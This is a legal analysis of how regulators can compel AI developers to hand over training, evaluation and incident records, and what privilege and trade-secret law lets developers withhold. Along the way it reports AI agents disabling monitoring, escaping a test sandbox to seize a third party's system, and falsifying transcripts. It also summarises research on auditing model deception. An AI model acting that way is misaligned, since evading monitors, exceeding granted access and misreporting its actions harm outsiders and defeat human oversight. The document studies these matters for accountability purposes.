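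California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither theory requires OpenAI to have sold the models that attacked Hugging Face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. For the public nuisance claim, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta pointed to the risk to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. His complaint also discusses agents that OpenAI used internally, which the company had said could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

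OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in. If a court rejects California's theories, the loss will not undo the subpoena, because an agency may investigate a possible violation it later fails to prove. But the ruling would give the next developer a better argument that a similar inquiry exceeds the state's authority.

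California has another power over OpenAI that it lacks over most developers. The OpenAI Foundation, a defendant in the suit, is a nonprofit. The attorney general supervises charities, and state law lets him demand records to find out whether they are carrying out their stated purposes. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, so records about the safety of an unreleased model would arguably be relevant. He could not use this power against Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation with shareholders, not a charity.

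### The Defense Production Act

The federal power best suited by subject matter is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to enforce or administer the Act. Presidents have delegated that authority to the Department of Commerce. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government direct industry for national defence, and has since widened the definition of national defence several times.

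The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to survey industries that matter to defence, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. Its last survey of the American AI sector was in 1994. President Biden used the Act more aggressively in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. The order directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks).

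The companies had to report how they were training these models, who possessed the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The duty applied once a company planned to train such a model, whether or not it had released the model or misled a customer. Commerce said it had started requiring reports by late January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would require them every quarter.

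Critics doubted that the Act allowed this. They objected that Congress had written it to increase production, not to restrict anything, and that AI did not present a national emergency. The memorandum finds both arguments legally dubious, which seems right because section 705 mentions neither condition. It gives more weight to the fact that the order demanded reports indefinitely, while earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. It also notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from companies. No judge had ruled on the question when the memorandum appeared, because nobody had sued.

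President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. This ended the duty to report but left section 705 unchanged, so a president could use it again with a new order.

The statute may also no longer be available. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025, when section 705 was due to expire along with other provisions. To use section 705 today, an official would have to point to a later extension or rely on the section's own wording, which preserves the power for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. Relying on that wording would be risky, because section 705 supports only inquiries that help to administer the rest of the Act, and a company could reasonably question whether anything remained to administer.

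The memorandum also discusses export controls, which Commerce administers and can investigate by subpoena. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so a developer that employs foreign researchers could face questions about who had access to controlled technology. When the memorandum appeared, the control list covered advanced chips but very little AI software beyond a narrow category for analysing drone imagery. Export controls could justify a demand for records of chip shipments or access to restricted technology, but they give Commerce little reason to ask for a model's safety test results.

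### The Securities and Exchange Commission

Anthropic opened itself to much closer attention from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2026, when it publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market. Once the SEC has issued a formal order of investigation into a possible violation of securities law, it can subpoena documents and testimony under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. For an AI developer, the most likely violation is a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important.

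The SEC can investigate unlisted companies, because the ban on fraud also covers private sales of shares. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC had subpoenaed OpenAI the previous December, while examining whether the company had misled investors. That inquiry followed Altman's brief removal as chief executive and concerned internal communications. Listed companies must also publish annual and quarterly reports, which the SEC can check against their records.

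Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document for the sale, states that the SEC has not judged its accuracy, but the SEC could later investigate safety claims in the document. Almazora describes one such claim, which concerns tests with an outside partner. An error left the testing environment connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models broke out and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

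If the SEC had reason to doubt that statement, it could demand the transcripts of those sessions and the analysis behind the conclusion. According to the same filing, Anthropic delayed a training run by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. If the SEC investigated that claim, it could demand security assessments and records of internal discussions about the delay, including material the FTC might struggle to connect to consumers.

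The SEC would be interested only in what matters to investors. For a company of Anthropic's size, a model failing an internal test may not affect the value of the shares enough to require disclosure, but a serious attack on outsiders probably would. The SEC's power therefore tends to grow after a safety problem has become expensive.

### New York's financial regulator

New York will soon have an office that deals specifically with frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and placed the office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the demands made in 2026 did not rely on it. It will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

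Those duties will require developers to write documents for the regulator, but do not by themselves entitle it to the underlying logs and test results. The department has long subpoenaed the financial industry, but the Financial Services Law is concerned with financial companies, so whether the new office can compel a developer's underlying records depends on what the RAISE Act and its rules allow. The state attorney general can already investigate a developer for fraud or other illegal conduct, and can sue to enforce the Act once it takes effect.

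### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these powers apply easily to a product with paying customers, but less easily to a model that the developer uses only for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, even if it is the company's most capable model.

| Power | What the inquiry must concern | What would bring an internal model within reach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Unfair or deceptive practices | A public claim about the model, or injury to people outside |
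| FTC special report order | The company's business and conduct, for a purpose within the FTC's authority | Possibly nothing more, but the FTC has not tested this in court |
| State attorney general's subpoena | Violations of state law | Deception, harm to residents or breach of a state AI law |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Administration of the Act for national defence | A presidential decision to use it, if the power is still in force |
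| SEC subpoena | Possible violations of securities law | A statement or omission important to investors |

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and uses thousands of copies of it for its own research. Its evaluators find that the model can switch off the software that monitors it, but managers decide to keep using it. The model harms nobody outside the company, and the company says nothing publicly. A safety regulator would be more interested in the test transcripts and the record of that decision than in almost anything in the company's marketing files. No federal agency has a power that clearly covers those records, and none would know to ask for them.

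A special report order comes closest, because it needs no suspected violation. The FTC could say it wanted to understand a practice that might later affect consumers or competition. A developer could cite Jackson's warning in *Morton Salt* about inquiries that stray too far from their proper subject. The FTC would probably win, given how courts have applied the test, but its argument would rest more on judicial deference than on any sign that Congress meant the agency to supervise unreleased models.

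California's attorney general has a more direct argument for demanding developers' records under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internally used models that might evade oversight, and forbids materially false statements about those risks. Because the attorney general enforces the law, he could argue that his subpoena power extends to records showing whether a company did what it promised in its framework. This is a good argument, but SB 53 covers only risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could respond that many tests and minor failures fall below that threshold.

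Federal regulators therefore have no clear way to obtain some safety records: tests of an unreleased model that the company has never described in public, reports of near misses that stayed inside its systems, and internal discussions about how much freedom to give the model. The same is true of records of computer permissions and monitoring failures until something goes wrong outside the company. In October 2026, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Curi described this as an industry-wide mandate, but an announcement cannot give an agency subpoena power that Congress has not granted.

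The range of records an agency can demand can also grow without a new statute. When a developer publishes a safety framework, describes an internal model to investors or reports an incident, an agency can test that statement against the underlying evidence. California, for example, could compare OpenAI's public count of 27 incidents with the number it heard in private. Each disclosure therefore exposes more of a developer's records to a subpoena, so a developer is harder to investigate if it says as little as the law allows.

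## Which training and evaluation records could a subpoena reach?

An agency with authority over a developer's conduct can demand almost any existing record that bears on that conduct. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the template for its 2025 study of companion chatbots, defines a document to include drafts, earlier versions and chat messages. The definition also covers material in systems such as GitHub, where programmers store code, and Jira, where they track work. The FTC made a similarly broad demand in 1971, when it subpoenaed punch cards and computer tapes from gas producers, along with the programming instructions needed to read them.

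A developer can't withhold a training log just because it is a computer file. The developer has better objections if the demand is vague, covers far more than the inquiry requires, or would mean creating new records.

### What a developer holds

| Record | Why it might be relevant | How a demand could define it | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and its sources | Privacy, or the origin of a harmful behaviour | By model, dataset and source | Volume |
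| Code | How the developer filtered data or rewarded answers | By function and version | Explaining it to outsiders |
| Training logs | Whether staff saw a problem as it arose | By training run and date | Separating useful entries from routine machine output |
| Saved model versions | When a behaviour first appeared | By version or date | Storage and security |
| Final weights | Only if the agency means to run the model | By model name | Security |
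| Evaluation designs, transcripts and scores | Whether safety claims were true | By type of test and model version | Collecting results from several teams |
| Incident logs | Harm to outsiders, or the accuracy of a public account | By incident and date | Matching records from different systems |
| Drafts of safety reports | What changed before publication | By report and section | Legal review |
| Staff messages | What managers knew, and when | By named people, subject and date | Searching and reviewing them |

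Training data takes up the most space. Meta said it trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 60 terabytes at about four bytes of text per token. But an agency seldom needs the text itself. According to CIO Dive, the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI asked the company to describe the data behind each model since mid-2020 and how it vetted its sources. A developer could answer most of that from contracts, download records and filtering rules.

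The relevance of code and training logs varies from file to file. The 2023 demand also covered how OpenAI retrained and refined its models, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). An inquiry into sycophancy would justify a demand for the code that scores a model's answers during this retraining and refinement, and for logs showing whether flattering answers scored higher. It would hardly justify a demand for the code that assigns work to computer chips. The agency can describe the code it wants by what the code does, without knowing any file names.

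Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. An agency might want these copies to find out when a dangerous behaviour appeared. Copying a model is easy. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. But nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading its weights, so a judge might ask what the agency planned to do with the copies. The developer would object mainly that the copies could be stolen, which is a concern about secrecy more than about the burden of complying.

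The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how large evaluation records can be. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted to a shared message board. The transcripts covered only agents that used the board, but OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Each transcript was so long that the three investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

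Based on those figures, the volume of records would probably be a bigger problem for the agency, which has to make sense of the files, than for the developer, which has to find and copy them.

Several companies may hold records of an incident. *The Decoder*, a technology news site, reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions in its analysis. OpenAI separately reconstructed what its agents had done and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. An agency could demand the raw logs, the reconstruction and the advisers' work and compare them, though a developer might claim legal privilege over some of the material.

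Drafts and messages are often the best evidence of what a company knew. In its companion chatbot order, the FTC asked for all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised over harmful effects. The order also covered products that a company was still developing or planned to release.

### How much work is too much

The main authority on burden also closely parallels a dispute over safety tests. In 1969 the American Gas Association, a trade group, for the first time reported a fall in the country's proved gas reserves. A senator passed on allegations that producers were concealing reserves to obtain higher regulated prices. In November 1971 the FTC subpoenaed eleven producers for the estimates they had made for their own purposes, such as bidding for drilling leases or borrowing from banks. It wanted to compare those estimates with the figures the industry reported.

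In *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc* (1977), a trial judge had limited an FTC subpoena to proved reserves, three years of records and a random sample of 100 of about 225 offshore fields. The full D.C. Circuit removed all three limits, with two judges dissenting. It held that a judge must measure relevance against the purpose in the FTC's resolution, not against charges the agency might bring later. A judge also could not refuse to enforce a subpoena because of its breadth unless compliance threatened to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations".

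The producers could not show that. The court thought the subpoenas were broad largely because the companies were large, and it noted that other producers had complied without undue effort. Negotiations had also reduced the work. The court restored the FTC's 1962 starting date because the agency needed estimates from before the decline for comparison. It refused to let the producers keep the documents at their own offices, which would have required the FTC to travel there and pay for copies.

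An agency could use the same reasoning to compare a developer's internal test results with its published safety report. The developer might reply that an internal test was experimental and unreliable. The gas producers similarly called the estimates in their bidding files speculative, but the court held that any estimate a company relied on in its business was relevant. If managers used a test result to decide whether to release a model, its unreliability would not be a good reason to withhold the result.

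A frontier developer would have a stronger objection to a subpoena if it argued that compliance would disrupt a training run, rather than that it would cost too much. It would have to show, with staff hours and schedules, that compliance would occupy the few engineers who understand the training system during the run, or tie up chips the run needed. A judge would be even harder to persuade if a competitor had already answered a similar demand.

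Even under *Texaco*, an agency may not get everything it asks for. The FTC had agreed to leave out the producers' raw field data, and the court accepted that change. A developer might negotiate a similar exception for the routine measurements that computers record every few seconds during training. *Texaco* is also a federal decision, so a state court would apply its own state's law to an attorney general's subpoena.

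### One demand, broad and then narrow

Some real demands are very broad. The Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and one of its 16 requests sought all materials relating to the unreleased model involved. The subpoena set no starting date for the requests and defined "relating to" as relevant in any way. A hypothetical case shows how a judge might treat such a demand.

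Suppose a company called Northlake sells a model named X. In its March 2026 safety report, Northlake told customers that X had never tried to switch off the software that monitors it during the company's tests. The FTC investigates whether this claim was deceptive and sends Northlake a civil investigative demand (CID) for "all records on the training of model X".

Northlake would probably lose an argument about authority or purpose. It sells the model and made the statement to customers. The CID identifies both the statement and the ban on deception, so it avoids the vagueness that defeated the CFPB in *ACICS*. Northlake could argue that customers didn't care about this kind of test, but under *Endicott Johnson* a judge would normally leave that question for a later case.

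Relevance is more mixed, because records of any training meant to stop X from interfering with its monitor bear directly on the statement, but electricity contracts and lists of broken chips do not. The FTC could argue that it can't know which records matter until it sees them. *Texaco* gives that argument some force, but it is stronger for training logs than for electricity bills.

The wording also makes the demand both too broad and too narrow. Northlake can't tell whether "training" includes work on an earlier model whose data its engineers reused. It could also argue that evaluation is not training and leave out the tests the FTC most needs.

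Suppose that 600 people worked on X over 20 months, and Northlake says that gathering all the records would take 30 engineers four months during its next training run. If Northlake can prove that, it has a serious argument under *Texaco* that the demand is too burdensome. Even then, a judge would be more likely to narrow the demand than to cancel it.

FTC staff then meet Northlake's lawyers and rewrite the demand. It now covers designs, transcripts and scores for all tests run between December 1, 2025 and March 15, 2026 that checked whether X would disable, evade or mislead its monitor. It also covers drafts of the part of the safety report about those tests, and messages about the tests from the nine people who ran them or approved the release.

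Every item now bears on the disputed statement. Northlake knows what to look for and has to search 15 weeks of messages from nine people, instead of 20 months of messages from 600. It has little left to dispute except secrecy and privilege. Narrowing the request would not have helped if the FTC had lacked authority.

A narrower demand can miss important evidence. If a contractor ran a worrying test in November, or a tenth employee warned about the results, the FTC would not see those records. The Hugging Face investigation was similarly limited. OpenAI set the dates it covered, so METR could not examine earlier incidents from training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report covered events before and after the attack, while METR and Redwood Research wrote 91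 pages mostly about a single week.

The FTC could reduce this risk by adding a written question, not limited to the nine people, that asks for the date and result of every test of this kind on any version of X, whoever ran it. If the answer included the November test, the FTC could ask for the transcript. It took a similar approach with the chatbot companies, often asking for an explanation and "Documents sufficient to show" the facts instead of every document.

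Agencies sometimes narrow their demands. In *FTC v. Rockefeller* (1977), a federal trial court in New York described how several banks had objected to subpoenas for an FTC study of the energy industry. The Commission rejected their arguments about authority and relevance but narrowed some of its requests to reduce the burden.

### Records, answers, access and new tests

An agency may want a developer to hand over existing records, answer questions, let officials use a model, or run new tests. The FTC's powers clearly cover only records and answers.

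| What the agency wants | FTC subpoena | FTC civil investigative demand | FTC special report order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Yes | Yes | Yes in practice, as attachments to the report |
| Written answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live access to a model | No clear power | No clear power | No clear power |
| New tests by the developer | No clear power | No clear power | No clear power |

The FTC Act lets the agency subpoena witnesses and "all documentary evidence relating to any matter under investigation", as quoted in *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner* on OpenJurist. That evidence must already exist. A civil investigative demand (CID) or special report order also requires the company to write something new. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and demanded 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

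A written answer can require a lot of calculation. The FTC asked chatbot companies for monthly user numbers and for the median and 95th percentile of time spent chatting. Few companies would have every figure ready, but they could calculate them from stored data. A company official had to swear that the report came from books, records and other data in the company's possession. If the company could not answer a question fully, it had to give what it had and explain the gap.

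For a safety test, the FTC could therefore ask Northlake to calculate how often X failed in 5,000 existing transcripts. It would have a much weaker case for ordering another 5,000 runs. It might argue that the model is data in Northlake's possession and that asking it a question is just a way of searching that data. Northlake would answer that the new transcripts do not exist until somebody runs the test. The statutory wording favours Northlake, though the point appears to be untested in court.

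New tests can also be expensive. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need substantial computing infrastructure. The results depend on the methods chosen, so if an agency ordered such a test, it could spend months arguing with the developer over how to run it.

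The FTC can get around the problem by buying access to a public model and testing it like any other customer. One of its rules also lets it demand electronic media and other tangible things for inspection, copying, testing or sampling. The FTC could argue that this covers a drive containing model weights, and then run the tests itself. It would need suitable hardware and a secure place to keep the weights. A developer would respond that an agency's rule can't extend the power Congress gave it, and *Loper Bright* makes that argument somewhat stronger.

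The broader wording of Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to require reports and to inspect a company's premises and property as well as its records. Officials could cite this wording to argue for supervised access to a model, but they would have to show that the section remains in force and that inspecting property includes running experiments on it.

### What documents alone can establish

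Some questions about a model can be answered with very little access to it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how simulated auditors' performance varied with how much of a model's inner workings they could see, how many queries they could make, and how much computing capacity they could use. Each auditor was a small neural network that the researchers trained for one task.

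In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor had enough computing capacity. The model's outputs already contained the information needed for the estimate, so an agency could make a similar one from a developer's logs if they contained enough suitable queries from both groups.

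Documents are much weaker evidence that the developer has been honest. In another task, the developer sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, and the auditor had to spot the switch. The researchers scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating real responses from false ones. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Scores rose when the auditor could see the model's internal calculations.

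The result for lies fell in between. The researchers tested auditors on four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, using replies that another project had labelled as honest or false. The auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the 3,000 transcripts and internal access. But on kinds of lies they had not trained on, the average fell to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. An agency can therefore learn a good deal from transcripts, and access to the model doesn't guarantee that it will catch a new kind of deception.

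These experiments show which technical questions saved inputs and outputs can answer, but they don't measure the value of memos, emails or testimony. The two tasks on group differences and switched responses also used very small models. In a deception case, the agency may care most whether managers read a bad test result before they approved the release. Access to the model couldn't prove that, but a draft or a message could.

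An agency with subpoena power can also check a suspicious record in ways the simulated auditors could not. It can ask for the original log as well as the summary, compare file histories, question the engineer who ran the test and seek copies from an outside evaluator. These checks matter even when a company is honest. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. The changes were small, but an investigator who relied on transcripts alone could have missed them.

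Subpoenaed records will not describe weaknesses that nobody has found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to documents from access to staff and to working systems. It describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A subpoena served the month before could have produced records of the system's design and earlier test results, but not of those vulnerabilities.

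### Records that no longer exist

A subpoena can't obtain a transcript that the developer never saved, or one that it deleted under an ordinary storage policy before it had any reason to expect an investigation. Developers have practical reasons to delete old model versions, which take up expensive storage, and to let chat messages expire.

Once a demand arrives, the company has to stop such deletions. The Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI to preserve anything that might be relevant and to report any loss immediately. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to describe it, identify who had destroyed it, and explain when, how and why. Investigators can learn from these answers that a lost transcript once existed and who may remember it, though the answers can't replace the transcript. OpenAI also had to hand over relevant material that it obtained after its first response.

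A developer's duty to preserve records can begin before a subpoena arrives. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if the agency has not yet opened an investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In civil cases, courts can also penalise a company that fails to preserve evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit. After a serious incident, a developer would therefore be unwise to keep deleting relevant logs, even if it has not received a formal demand.

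Keeping records could burden a developer more than handing them over. If a developer saves a large model every few hours, an order to keep every version could fill its storage and interrupt training. The agency could reduce this burden by requesting only one version from each week and every version that staff used in a safety test. It would have to decide quickly, since the developer might overwrite unselected versions within days.

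A duty to preserve records doesn't require a company to create them. If Northlake never logged what its agents did overnight, the FTC could ask why, but it couldn't punish Northlake under the CID for lacking a log. A statute could fill that gap. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to keep records as well as hand them over. California's SB 53 has a much narrower rule. A large frontier developer that removes information from a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, but not necessarily the transcripts behind it.

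Logs can also be erased before a developer notices an incident. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face case and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. A developer that routinely erased agent logs after five days would have lost the earliest ones before it knew to investigate.

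## What may a developer withhold, and how are its secrets protected?

A developer can refuse to hand over a relevant record if a legal privilege covers it, but few of its technical secrets are privileged. If a competitor might profit from a record, courts usually still order the developer to produce it and expect the agency to guard it carefully.

### When lawyers commission a safety test

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the facts and no reasonable way to get them elsewhere. Judges almost never make lawyers reveal their opinions about a case.

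Both protections apply to administrative subpoenas. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the IRS had issued a summons for questionnaires that a drug company's general counsel had sent to managers abroad about suspicious payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that privilege covered the managers' replies, even those from employees too junior to act on the lawyers' advice. The privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so the IRS could still ask the managers whom they had paid.

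Suppose Northlake, the imaginary developer whose safety report the FTC doubted, had its lawyers hire an outside laboratory to test whether model X would switch off its monitor. The lawyers then wrote a memo on what the results meant for Northlake's liability. Northlake could withhold the memo, but its claim to withhold the laboratory's report would be much weaker, judging by rulings on companies whose lawyers hired investigators after a data breach.

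The best known of these companies is Capital One, which had employed the security firm Mandiant under a standing contract since 2015. After the bank discovered a large theft of customer data in July 2019, its outside law firm engaged Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, but Willkie (2020) notes that the report also went to about fifty bank employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank claimed that it was protected as work product.

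According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District Court Finds Cybersecurity Forensics Report Is Not Protected Work Product*, courts in that region ask whether litigation was a real likelihood when the investigator wrote the document, and whether the company would have obtained essentially the same document even without the prospect of litigation. Capital One had a good argument on the first question because the first customer lawsuit arrived weeks before Mandiant finished its report, but it lost on the second. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce the report, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected its objections in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

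Other companies have lost for similar reasons. Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers had attacked, said that its usual security adviser had run a separate business investigation. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the judge found that the firm's understanding of the attack seemed to come entirely from the consultant its lawyers had hired, and that the firm had wanted the consultant's cybersecurity expertise rather than help with legal advice. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes how Rutter's only suspected a breach when it hired its investigator, so the judge did not accept that the report was prepared mainly for an identifiable lawsuit. McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins* reports that the restaurant company McMenamins lost in December 2023 because the court thought its report served business purposes.

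Experian won after its outside lawyers hired the investigator once the company had learned of a possible incident, according to Winston & Strawn's *Work Product Privilege Extended to Breach Forensic Report* (2017). The judge also gave weight to Experian's own incident team not having received the full report. Target protected most of its lawyers' investigation by running a separate one for ordinary business needs. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) advises companies to keep such investigations truly separate and to pay the investigators from the legal budget where possible. The law firm had itself engaged Mandiant for Capital One, whose claim failed even though the bank later relabelled Mandiant's fees as legal expenses.

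Northlake's claim would almost certainly fail if the laboratory had run a routine test before release. The company would have needed the results anyway to decide whether to release X, its engineers would have used them to fix the model, and nobody would yet have been threatening to sue. The claim would be weaker still if Northlake had promised such a test in its safety policy.

Northlake's privilege claim would be stronger after an incident that made a lawsuit likely. It could then run a separate investigation for its lawyers and keep the findings from its engineers. But engineers can't fix a weakness they aren't allowed to read about, so trying hard to preserve privilege may make a model less safe. The separate investigation might also fail to protect the transcripts. They would probably count as factual work product, and if Northlake had since deleted that version of X, the FTC could argue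 that it had a substantial need for them because nobody could repeat the test.

Developers can also invoke the *Kovel* doctrine, under which attorney-client privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer understand complex information, much as an interpreter would. The Circuit Rider, a journal for lawyers, explains that most courts then ask whether the primary purpose of a communication was legal, while a minority require only that legal advice was one significant purpose. Federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, use the primary-purpose test, while the D.C. Circuit uses the significant-purpose test.

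A US appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, recently upheld privilege for an investigation into a bribery scandal that FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had asked lawyers to conduct, although the company also used the findings in its business. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) argues that a breach investigation should likewise stay privileged even if it also serves a business purpose, provided that legal risk prompted it and lawyers directed it. That would help a developer after an attack on outsiders, but would do less for one that puts a lawyer's name on its ordinary testing programme.

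In *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*, the lawyers Kambli, Nieves and Torchinsky urge AI companies to commission a "privileged AI risk assessment" before any subpoena arrives, including a check on whether internal evidence supports their public safety claims. The advice a company received from its lawyers would be privileged, but the existing test results they reviewed would not, because a company cannot make an old document privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

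Under the FTC's rules, a company that claims privilege must list the documents it is withholding, explain each claim and hand over any parts that are not privileged. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to one agency can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can share privileged material with their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no such exception, which gives them a good reason not to show a regulator their lawyers' analysis of an incident, even if they would otherwise be willing.

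### What the company must produce and its executives may refuse

A developer can't withhold records on the grounds that they might show it committed a crime. The Fifth Amendment says that nobody may "be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", but the Supreme Court has long limited that right to individuals.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade demanded papers from Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that supplied the trade. The Supreme Court held that Hale could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination on the company's behalf, reasoning that a state creates a corporation and grants it powers, so the government may inspect how the corporation has used them. But the Court also held that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable searches, and it called this subpoena "far too sweeping". A developer can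 therefore object that a demand is too broad, but not that the records are incriminating.

Handing over a company's files can incriminate the person who does it. Randy Braswell was the president and only shareholder of two companies. When a grand jury subpoenaed their records, he argued that by producing them he would be admitting that the records existed and that he had them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had to comply because he held the records on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had produced them. The dissenters thought the Court was still forcing him to help convict himself. The head of a small AI start-up would be in Braswell's position, while a large developer can ask someone who wouldn't be incriminated to collect the files.

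Executives have more protection when an agency wants them to speak. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official had not produced the union's books, and the Supreme Court held that he could refuse to say where they were. An executive facing FTC questions, as some at Anthropic now are, could refuse to say what she knew about an attack by the company's agents if a truthful answer might help convict her. She would have to claim the privilege question by question, and she could not use it merely to spare the company embarrassment or a civil lawsuit. It would not cover her old messages, because nobody forced her to write them.

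In a civil case, a judge or jury may hold an executive's silence against her. The company must still give the agency its own written answers. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a corporation must appoint someone who can answer for it without incriminating himself.

*Kordel* also addressed the danger of running civil and criminal inquiries at the same time. The Food and Drug Administration had sent a company written questions in a civil case while considering a prosecution. An officer answered them and was later convicted. The Court upheld the conviction because he could have claimed the privilege but did not. It suggested that the result might differ if the government brought a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

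AI developers have some reason to worry that their testimony to the FTC could be used to prosecute them. Kambli and colleagues note that an executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting individuals who use AI to break into computer systems. The FTC cannot bring criminal charges itself, but it can pass evidence to prosecutors who promise to keep it confidential. Prosecuting an engineer whose AI agents escaped a test would usually require proof of what she knew or intended, and her testimony to the FTC might supply it. Before answering the agency's first question, an executive therefore needs to decide whether to stay silent, perhaps with advice from her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company rather than her.

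### Why secrecy is rarely a reason to refuse

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods, unpublished test results and model weights can all qualify. But the Supreme Court observed in 1979 that trade secrets have no absolute privilege against disclosure, even in a lawsuit between private parties. A judge enforcing an agency's subpoena will usually assume the agency will follow its confidentiality rules, but may add conditions if those rules seem too weak.

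When the FTC uses compulsory process to obtain material for an investigation of a possible violation, Section 21 of the FTC Act bars it from releasing the material to the public without the owner's consent. The section also exempts the material from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The FTC may use the material in a case, where the company can ask the judge for a protective order. The agency may share the material with other law enforcement agencies and can't withhold it from Congress, but it must tell the company if Congress requests information the company marked confidential. An FTC employee who makes information public without authority commits a crime.

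Records submitted under a special report order for an industry study are less fully protected, because the FTC may not be looking for a violation. The FTC can publish what it learns, but it must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If it disagrees with a company about whether something is confidential, it must give the company ten days' notice before releasing the information, so that the company can go to court.

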